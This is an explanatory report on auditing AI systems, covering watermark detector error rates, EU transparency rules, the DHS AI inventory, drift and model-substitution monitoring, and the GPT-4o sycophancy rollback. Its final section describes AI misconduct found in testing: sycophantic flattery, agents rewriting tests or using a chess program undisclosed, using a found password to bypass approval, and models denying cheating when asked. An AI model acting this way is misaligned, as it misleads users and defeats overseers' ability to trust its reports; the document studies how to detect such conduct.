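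### Error rates and rare marks

To judge a detector, an auditor needs three figures:

- **False-positive rate:** the share of unmarked items that it flags.
- **Detection rate:** the share of marked items that it flags.
- **Survival:** the detection rate after a specified change, such as cropping an image, compressing a recording or paraphrasing a text, with the detector's threshold unchanged.

A provider can raise the detection rate by lowering the detector's threshold, but the detector will then flag more unmarked items. A detection rate published without a false-positive rate therefore means little.

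Even a low false-positive rate can mislead when marked content is rare. Suppose a newspaper checks 10,000 submitted articles, of which 100 carry a watermark, with a detector that has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. It correctly flags 90 articles. It also flags 1% of the other 9,900, or 99 articles. More than half of the flagged articles are unmarked. In general, if m is the share of items with a mark, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate:

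share of flags that are correct = (m × d) ÷ [m × d + (1 − m) × f]

| Articles with a mark | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of 10,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 of 10,000 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10 of 10,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

If the false-positive rate were one in 10,000, about 99% of the flags in the middle row would be correct. OpenAI gave the volume of false flags as one reason for not releasing a text watermark in 2024. According to Nemecek and colleagues, no company that has deployed a text watermark has published how it calibrated its detector.

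A correct flag can mislead too. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark shows that the model was involved, not that it wrote the text, so an article a journalist wrote and Claude edited may also carry it. An unflagged article may still come from a model that adds no watermark.

### What the EU expects of providers

Article 50 of the AI Act, in force for new systems since August, requires providers to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that people who see the content also need a way to detect the mark.

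The Act sets four quality requirements, which the guidelines define. A solution is effective if it lets people distinguish the system's output from other content, reliable if it does so accurately under normal conditions, and robust if it stays accurate after ordinary changes and deliberate attacks. It is interoperable if detection works across different providers' systems.

The guidelines also exempt spelling corrections, translations and source code from marking, but not AI-generated summaries. The loudest complaint about Claude's watermark concerned source code, which the law does not require Anthropic to mark.

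The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. For most content, signatories must use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and very short text needs no watermark. Fingerprints and logs are optional.

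Signatories must also offer a detector free of charge, though smaller providers may charge for heavy use. They must measure its error rates on marked and unmarked content of different lengths and kinds, then repeat the measurements after the content has been compressed, cropped, paraphrased, repeatedly translated, or printed and scanned. They must test deliberate attempts to remove or copy the mark as well.

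The code does not specify an acceptable error rate. Until the EU endorses common benchmarks, signatories test against their own benchmarks and show the documentation to authorities on request. One provider could describe a false-positive rate of 1% as low while another achieved 0.01%, and the public might never learn of the difference.

Providers may restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as researchers, journalists and regulators, because the results can mislead. The newspaper example supports this caution. But the restriction may leave ordinary readers with no way to check a suspicious article, and the duty was largely meant to make such checks possible.

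By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal showing which detector to use. This is more convenient and can also reduce false positives. Someone who ran twenty independent detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, would get at least one false flag on about 18% of unmarked items.

### Do generators add marks, and do platforms keep them?

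Before the duty began, most image generators did not comply. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used ones and found adequate watermarking in 38% and adequate deepfake labelling in 8%. *AI Watermarking* (2026) identifies only three companies that had deployed invisible watermarks by September 2025: Google, Meta and Amazon. These figures are a baseline for judging the law, and repeating the 50-generator test now would be an easy way to measure its effect.

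A mark helps the public only if it survives on the platform where people see the content. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded outputs from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin, and they commonly stripped those signals afterwards. The researchers also had experts examine 500 real posts on sensitive topics. The platforms had labelled only a third of the deepfakes that the experts identified.

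The provider of an image generator can fully comply with Article 50 of the AI Act even if most viewers never learn that its images are AI-generated. The Commission's guidelines encourage platforms to preserve marks, but the Act doesn't require this of platforms that only host other people's content. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists labelling as one possible measure.

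An auditor should also check whether a file's metadata and watermark agree. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), researchers attached valid signed metadata to watermarked AI images. The metadata described the images as edited and did not mention AI. A deployed verification tool then displayed an image as human-edited, although the watermark was intact. The signature proves who signed the metadata and that nobody has changed it since, but the metadata can still be false.

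### Documents about models and how the index scores them

Published documents have the same weakness. A system card, which a developer publishes with a model, usually describes the model's intended uses, test results and safeguards. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities the developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A public register or inventory lists the AI systems an organisation uses.

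The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much the developers of large general-purpose models disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check each company's disclosures against 100 indicators on topics such as training data, the model's properties, and its use after release. A company's score is the number of indicators that its disclosures satisfy.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, covers 13 companies. The average score was 40, down from 58 in the 2024 edition. IBM came first, and xAI and Midjourney came last. Part of the fall in the average may reflect a harder test. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers added new indicators and made several old ones stricter. They also scored some companies for the first time.

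A low score on the index can also partly reflect a company's refusal to take part, because companies that answer the researchers' questions can reveal information missing from their public documents. In the 2024 edition, developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in this way, which is a real achievement for the index. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, and six whose reports the researchers compiled, including Anthropic and xAI.

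The index's main limitation is that it scores whether developers disclose information, not whether that information is true. Suppose one developer publishes an honest test showing that its model often gives dangerous advice, and another publishes an invented result showing that its model never does. Both could earn the point for disclosing safety tests. A high score gives auditors more claims to check, but it is not evidence that those claims are correct or that the model is safe. The scores also go out of date quickly. The 2025 edition assessed models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which their developers have since replaced.

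### The Homeland Security inventory

US federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI systems, and the Department of Homeland Security's is a hard test of whether these inventories inform the public. The department uses AI in immigration enforcement, where a mistake can lead to someone's detention. Its inventory includes more than 50 "high-impact" uses, meaning those where the system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The department must test and monitor these uses, assess their impact and provide human oversight.

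In February, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the January 2026 inventory contained the required information. In October, however, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department had not met even the minimal standards set by the Trump administration, and that the public could not assess the risks of particular systems.

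The entry for Mobile Fortify, an app immigration officers use to identify people from their faces and fingerprints, helps explain how both assessments are possible. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the inventory's response to the question about monitoring for harm to civil rights is "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The entry includes no results or error rate. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also states that it does not test or evaluate the matching models, which another agency operates. The form is complete, but a reader still can't tell how often the app identifies the wrong person.

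Classification is another problem. The department presumed that ELITE, a tool that extracts people's addresses from records such as warrants, was high-impact, but then decided that it was not, saying that officers review the leads before acting. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this defence a fallacy, because AI output influences the people who review it. The hiring experiments partly support her, because reviewers sometimes correct a tool and sometimes follow it closely. Human review is a poor reason to exempt ELITE from safeguards unless the department has measured what officers do with its leads.

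Revisions can also remove information. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the January inventory with an update posted in July, three months after the deadline for documenting safeguards:

- Customs and Border Protection downgraded a traveller identity tool from high-impact without giving a reason, and deleted the description of its safeguards.
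- ICE reclassified a licence-plate reader as a pilot, which exempts it from most of the requirements, although it had been in operation since September 2025.
- A translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, but the January inventory listed it as not yet deployed.
- ICE retired a résumé screener that it had introduced only in January.

The update improved some entries. The translation tool's entry now names the vendor, the risks and the measures against them, and the department reclassified one airport screening tool as high-impact. But anyone who relied only on the current version would not know about the deleted safeguards. A register needs a public history of changes, for the same reason that New York's bias audits do.

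The rules behind the register have since weakened. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the department's new policy lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including bans on particular uses.

### Checking a document against the running system

An auditor can find false entries in public documentation by checking each entry against the system it describes. In a 2024 review, GAO checked the two cybersecurity systems in Homeland Security's AI inventory and found that one was not AI. To find missing entries, an auditor can start with the systems in use and check whether each is documented. The department's inspector general found 66 uses of AI that were on an internal list but not in the public inventory, with no formal justification for leaving them out. An auditor without an internal list could search purchase records, software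 accounts and network logs.

To check a system card, the auditor first confirms that it describes the version in use, then picks a claim that a test could disprove. Suppose a card reports that a model refuses 99% of requests for a certain kind of dangerous information. The auditor sends 1,000 such requests to the finished product, and it refuses 960. At a true rate of 99%, it would refuse about 990, and chance would rarely move that number by more than about six, so the card's figure does not hold for this product. The figure may still have been accurate for the model the developer tested, if a deployer has since changed the prompt or removed a filter. To check a safety framework, the auditor can compare dates. If the developer promised to finish a test before release, the test logs should be older than the release.

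Some claims are beyond an outsider's reach. Nemecek and colleagues sorted the claims about Claude's watermark by the evidence needed to settle them.

| Anthropic's claim | Evidence needed | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| It adds no hidden characters or extra tokens | The text and the token count | Anyone |
| It has no practical effect on quality | Matched outputs with and without the watermark | Outsiders, if Anthropic releases them |
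| It survives light editing | Scores from the real detector on edited text | Outsiders, if Anthropic gives them access |
| It does not identify users | Records of how Anthropic assigns keys | An auditor with inside access |

Outsiders could check only one claim on Claude itself, the one about hidden characters and tokens, and it proved correct. The last claim, that the mark does not identify users, is the hardest to check. A company could give each customer a different key and then trace a text to a customer by finding which key matched. The text would contain no name or number, and no outside test could distinguish this from the use of one shared key. The published method does not identify users, but only an inspection of the company's records could show that the deployed method doesn't either.

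### Secrecy and the case for disclosure

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret. Anyone who obtained a watermark's key could remove the mark, or add it to a person's writing to discredit them. Unlimited access to a detector is also risky, because an attacker could keep editing a text until the detector stopped flagging it. The code of practice therefore encourages limits on the number of queries, and it protects trade secrets in the documents that authorities receive. A law enforcement agency can also argue that a detailed account of its tools would help people evade them.

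These reasons apply to keys, code and operational details, but much less to test results. A provider that publishes its detector's false-positive rate does not help anyone forge a watermark. Publishing an error rate for Mobile Fortify would not help anyone defeat the app either, unless the rate were broken down by the conditions under which the app fails. Nemecek and colleagues propose releasing matched outputs, disclosing the watermark's settings, and having accredited auditors examine what has to stay confidential.

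Another option is to disclose information only to the regulator. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour this, but argues that private disclosure cannot replace public information. New York's experience supports that argument. The city's regulator missed most of the potential violations that state auditors later found, but researchers outside government had already identified many defects in the bias audits. They could do so only because employers had to publish the audits.

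## Detecting changes in a deployed model's behaviour

A system card or audit report describes a system at one point in time, and it can become inaccurate as soon as the system or its use changes. An employer that approved a résumé screener in January needs a way to check in June whether the screener still behaves the same way.

### Four kinds of change

Two kinds of drift can occur even when nobody has modified the tool. Data drift is a change in the mix of inputs. For example, an employer that starts advertising on a new website might attract more people who are changing careers. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If a job comes to require a new accounting program, a résumé that deserved a high score last year may not deserve one now. If x is the résumé and y is the correct assessment, data drift is a change in P(x), and concept drift is a change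 in P(y | x), the probability of each assessment given the résumé.

The vendor can replace the model, or keep it and change the prompts, settings, tools or servers around it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X.

Rerunning a fixed set of résumés helps to tell these changes apart.

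| What changed | Scores of the fixed résumés | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Same | New applicants differ from earlier ones |
| Relation between inputs and correct answers | Same | High-scoring recruits do worse in the job |
| Vendor's model | Different | The version record shows a new model |
| Prompts, settings or tools | Different | The model version is the same |

### What a 2023 study found in ChatGPT

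*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. On questions that asked the models to think step by step about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 usually skipped the reasoning and just answered "No".

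Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study's first version, pointed out that all 500 test numbers were prime. The critics added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, the model's behaviour had changed without any change in its ability.

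Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers of their own, and the 84% and 51% come from this revised test. The two results probably differ because the critics excluded numbers with factors below 30, while most of the composite numbers in the revised test are divisible by 2 or 5, and the March version could spot those.

The distinction between ability and behaviour matters less to a business that relies on the model. The June version of GPT-4 also added text around the code it wrote. A programmer could delete the text, but software that ran the output directly would fail. The episode also shows why testing the résumé screener only on strong candidates could not distinguish a better model from one that approves everybody.

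### The monitoring loop

Monitoring begins with a baseline. When the employer approves the screener, it saves the scores of the fifty test résumés over several runs, along with the model version, prompt and settings. The résumés should include strong, weak and borderline candidates.

Next, the employer chooses a metric. Counting how many résumés cross the cut-off is simple, but the average score is more sensitive. Suppose each résumé's score typically varies by 4 points between runs. The average of fifty scores varies by about 0.6 points (4 ÷ √50), so a shift of 3 points would be obvious even if few résumés crossed the cut-off. Changes that cancel out may not show up in the average, so the employer needs both measures.

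An employer that uses a model to screen job applicants has to sample real applications as well as test the model on a fixed set of résumés, because the fixed set cannot show when a new kind of applicant starts applying. The employer then sets an alarm threshold based on how much the model's results varied across the baseline runs. Rao and colleagues report that some practitioners were unsure what to do after monitoring found an anomaly.

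If an alarm goes off, the engineer repeats the test, checks the version records and, if possible, sends the same résumés to the model without the vendor's prompt. The remedy may be a rollback to the earlier version, which works only if someone has kept it. According to the critique of the ChatGPT study, OpenAI maintained old versions for only a few months in 2023. An employer therefore needs a fallback, such as stopping automatic rejections. It should also review the applicants the faulty version rejected, which could mean a week's applicants if the test runs weekly.

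### Measuring changed inputs

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a distribution has moved. The analyst divides inputs or scores into bins and compares each bin's earlier share, e, with its current share, a:

PSI = sum over all bins of (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

Suppose 50% of applicants used to have under five years' experience, 30% had five to ten years and 20% had more. The shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%.

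| Experience | e | a | (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.022 |
| 5 to 10 years | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Over 10 years | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.041 |

The population stability index (PSI) is about 0.06. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 indicates a small change and one above 0.25 indicates a large change.

These thresholds do not account for sample size. With ten equally common bins and 100 applicants in each period, the PSI would average nearly 0.2 even if nothing had changed. The index also misses movement within a bin and changes in how two characteristics combine. If experienced applicants used to be mostly engineers and are now mostly accountants, separate PSIs for experience and occupation could both be zero. A PSI calculated on inputs cannot detect concept drift, because it contains no information about correct answers.

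A new category causes a different problem, because the formula would divide by its earlier share, which is zero. The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average. It always lies between 0 and 1, and is about 0.11 in the example. In *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026) chose this measure for Microsoft's office software because it reacts strongly when a category is common in real use but absent from the test data.

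### When correct answers arrive late or never

The most direct way to detect concept drift is to track accuracy, but this requires knowing the actual outcomes. A lender that counts defaults within twelve months will learn in December how accurate its model's predictions were for the previous December's applicants. By then, the model may have made a year of bad decisions. Lenders and employers usually don't learn how rejected applicants would have performed.

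Human reviewers can fill part of the gap by checking a random sample of recent decisions, but the sample has to be fairly large. If the error rate rises from 5% to 8%, a reviewer who checks 100 decisions can expect to find three more errors, which could easily be chance. In a sample of 1,000, the expected increase is thirty, which is hard to attribute to chance. Reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the tool, so their judgments can stand in for outcomes but don't prove that the tool is accurate.

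Vadlamani and colleagues therefore argue that auditors should estimate the risk that a system has broken a requirement, rather than report only a pass or fail. For the screener, it would be more honest to report that "between 3% and 9% of decisions were wrong" than that "the tool is accurate".

### False alarms from repeated checks

Checking one tool every week raises the risk of a false alarm in the same way as testing many jobs at once. If each check has a 5% false-positive rate and the checks are independent, the employer has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). Staff who investigate several false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

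The simplest way to correct for repeated testing is to require stronger evidence at each check. If each weekly check has a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the risk of at least one false alarm over a year stays near 5%. But an analyst who treats every week separately can miss a small change that persists for months.

Another method uses e-values, which accumulate evidence over time. They work like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If nothing has changed, someone who starts with £1 has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching £20, however often they check the balance. Raising an alarm when the balance reaches £20 therefore limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% over the whole period. Small changes take longer to detect.

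### Rerunning fixed prompts

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses e-values to monitor language models. The system typically sends the same set of prompts every few hours, 800 short requests in all, and converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then measures how far the new answers are from the baseline answers. To see whether chance could explain the distance, it mixes the baseline and new answers, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a split produces a distance at least as large.

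In controlled trials, the system detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and a compressed model at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. On real services in November 2025, almost every check of one provider's version of the Kimi K2 model triggered an alarm, while the version from Moonshot, the model's developer, never did. Comparing a service with a baseline is of little use if the service is always changing.

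Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper test. At the lowest temperature, a model normally begins its answer to a given prompt with the same word every time. For some prompts, though, two words are almost equally likely to come first, and the first word varies. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break this tie, so that the model always starts with the same word. An unchanged model would give the same first word three times in a row on such a prompt a quarter of the time. The chance of it doing so on all of five such prompts is about one in a thousand.

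Researchers monitored 53 low-cost services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of these: the provider had redirected requests for a model from the company Mistral to an entirely different Mistral model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per service per year. The method requires suitable prompts, which the researchers found on only 78% of the services they examined.

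These tests can alert the résumé-tool vendor to a change within hours, but a different first word doesn't mean worse hiring decisions, so the vendor still has to rerun the fifty résumés.

### Is it still the same model?

A customer may also want to know whether a provider serves the model it advertises. A provider can save money by compressing a model or substituting a cheaper one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a service's answers with answers from a trusted copy. They count the positions at which two answers contain the same token, and calculate:

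distance = average match within the service's answers + average match within the trusted copy's answers − 2 × average match between them

If two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and two answers from different sources match at 10, the distance between the sources is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. The distance should be close to zero if both sources serve the same model. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected altered models 77% of the time.

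Gao and colleagues tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 differed from the versions Meta had released. At the test's 5% false-positive rate, chance would explain only one or two of these differences. However, a difference does not prove that a service is cheating, because *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that ordinary differences in serving software can produce false results. It also found that the test was hardly better than chance when a substitute model supplied only a fifth of the answers.

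Newer methods address both problems. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in a trial and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, but that is too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 17%. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for partial substitution. A legitimate change of settings tends to shift all answers slightly, whereas a substitute adds individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give.

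A customer whose tests find no evidence of substitution can report that, but can't conclude that the model is genuine. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which examined 17 unofficial resellers of AI models, warns that a close enough imitation could pass such tests.

### Analysing real conversations privately

Fixed prompts cannot reveal problems that arise only in real use, but reading users' conversations would invade their privacy. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) instead uses a language model to extract features of each conversation, such as the task, while leaving out personal details. It then groups similar conversations, and a model describes each group. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such descriptions, explains that Clio also removes small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations, and has another model check the descriptions for personal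 details.

These precautions depend on models following instructions. Google's Urania system offers stronger protection through differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies Urania to requests for AI images. Both approaches can hide rare events, which may include dangerous behaviours.

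Levit and colleagues describe a Microsoft system that labels each request by 21 characteristics, such as its purpose and the length of answer the user wants. Only these labels leave the protected environment. Analysts can use them to check whether the test data still resemble real use, although the labels describe what users ask for more than how well the model responds.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations after software had removed identifying information. Another model checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and its successor, partly because OpenAI also changed system prompts. A baseline from a single week could therefore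 be misleading.

The researchers also tried to predict rates of misbehaviour by having an unreleased model answer the last message in old conversations. When a rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But they expected one kind of cheating, "calculator hacking", in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2. Even at that higher rate, a sample of 1,000 responses would contain no example about 70% of the time, so companies need very large samples to monitor rare faults. The study left out business customers and software that calls OpenAI's models directly, so its rates may not apply to a résumé screener.

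### Faults that evaluations missed

Users sometimes notice a problem before the developer's tests detect it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One fault sent requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and, after a routine change on 29 August, 16% in the worst hour. At the initial rate, a test of fifty separate requests would have had only a one-in-three chance of including an affected one.

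Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed the server routing, reversed the other changes and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

The following spring, users of Claude Code, its programming tool, complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes around the models:

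- On 4 March, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March, a fault in a cost-saving feature began to delete Claude's earlier reasoning repeatedly in some sessions. Engineers fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, a new instruction limited the length of answers. Weeks of testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests then revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

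None of these changes affected developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's interface. A monitor that tested only that interface would have missed them, so an organisation needs to test the finished product its staff or customers use.

### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed the company's checks.

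OpenAI's update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. During training, reward signals determine which kinds of answer a model becomes more likely to give. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

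| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None existed |

The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that was too agreeable to ordinary ones. The expert testers did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update on the basis of favourable numbers despite these vague warnings, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

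The decision is understandable, since a company that stopped every update that felt wrong would release very little. But the user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's trials use measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on the same kind of rating. A model that learned to please users would do well in such a trial whether or not its answers were good for them. OpenAI's behavioural specification, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, so the company could have delayed the release to test for it.

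OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected its effect to be fairly subtle.

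## Testing the conduct of AI assistants and agents

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released its April 2025 update, and such tests are hard to write. A test of conduct has to show what a model will do when it has a chance to flatter a user, hide a mistake, cheat on a task or exceed its instructions. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes this as a significantly harder scientific problem than testing what a model can do.

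### What the model is supposed to do

Testers need a standard to judge conduct against, and some companies publish one as a behavioural specification. OpenAI's Model Spec is largely about whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. Businesses or users can change only some of the rules. The document also includes examples of good and bad answers.

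Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on Claude's judgment than on fixed rules. It contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, but most of it explains how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. When Claude's aims conflict, it should generally prioritize safety, which includes not undermining human oversight.

Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

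Microsoft's rule about failing a task is probably the easiest of these to test, because an observer can usually see whether a model broke a rule to finish. Graders are more likely to disagree about whether Claude showed good judgment. But a specification with only strict rules would give a model little guidance in unforeseen situations. The three documents differ enough that one action could satisfy one company's specification and breach another's, so anyone comparing models from several companies needs a separate standard.

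### From a rule to a scenario

Suppose the employer adds an agent that arranges interviews, and its specification includes Microsoft's rule. In a simulated office, a tester could ask the agent to book ten interviews by Friday. The calendar requires a manager's approval, the manager is away, and a shared folder contains the manager's password. The agent passes if it reports that it can't finish the task, and fails if it uses the password.

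The tester then varies the deadline, the wording and the kind of obstacle, and runs each version many times. Some versions should allow the agent to book without approval, so that it can't pass by never booking anything.

Other kinds of conduct need different situations:

| Conduct | Situation | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | A user asks about a weak business plan, sometimes as its author and sometimes as a possible investor | The model praises the plan more to its author |
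| Deception | The agent can't open one of ten files, and the user asks whether it read them all | It answers yes |
| Cheating | The agent has to repair a program until it passes a set of tests | It changes the tests instead |
| Exceeding instructions | A recruiter asks for drafts of rejection letters | It sends them |

The instructions also have to be clear, or evaluators may mistake a misunderstanding for misconduct. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra was told that the task tested "your ability to play chess". The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang argued that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. When the instructions explained that the phrase meant relying on its own thinking, the model used the chess program in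 none of five attempts.

This is good evidence that the wording caused much of the apparent cheating. It doesn't excuse the model for not mentioning the chess program, and the added definition may also have made it more obvious that somebody was checking.

### Grading the transcripts

A transcript of an agent's work can run to hundreds of pages, so testers often use another language model to grade it. AISI counts it as cheating when a model leaves the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI gives its grader the model's reasoning as well as its actions. It revised the grader several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating the grader missed by using cases that people had found by hand. The grader may still miss some cases, so AISI treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds.

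Graders can miss a lot. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes HackBench, a test that Meta built from 169 agent transcripts. Each transcript contains an average of 264 commands, and typically only one of them is a cheat. The grader has to identify the right one. Its score, called F1, combines precision (the share of flagged commands that really are cheating) with recall (the share of cheating commands that it flags):

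F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100. A grader would score about the same if it found 65% of the cheating commands and if 65% of the commands it flagged were cheating. Meta inserted the cheating into 128 of the transcripts, and finding the exact command is harder than deciding whether an agent cheated. Even so, these scores are too low for anyone to trust a grader without checking its results.

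To check a grader, people need to read transcripts it passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose it flags 50 of 1,000 runs, and reviewers confirm 40 of these. They also read a random 200 of the other 950 and find two failures. At that rate, the grader missed about 9.5 failures (950 × 2 ÷ 200), so the best estimate is about 50 failures in total, or 5% of runs. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, though, and the number missed could plausibly exceed 30. When NIST reviewed agent transcripts for cheating, it had people confirm every successful case it reported. This removes false alarms, but NIST acknowledges that its tool may have missed other cases.

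Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable way to find out. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in an AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most did not admit it when asked.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids much of the grading problem by building detectable shortcuts into programming tasks. Software records when an agent takes one. This makes the count more reliable, but only for the planted shortcuts.

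### What zero failures can show

A failure rate should come with a confidence interval. If 50 of 1,000 independent runs fail, the observed rate is 5%, and the 95% interval is about 3.8% to 6.5%.

A perfect result also leaves room for failures. If p is the true failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

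(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

An agent that fails on one in every thousand tasks would still have about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure.

| Runs without a failure | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A rate of 0.1% sounds small, but an agent that handles a million tasks a month could fail a thousand times.

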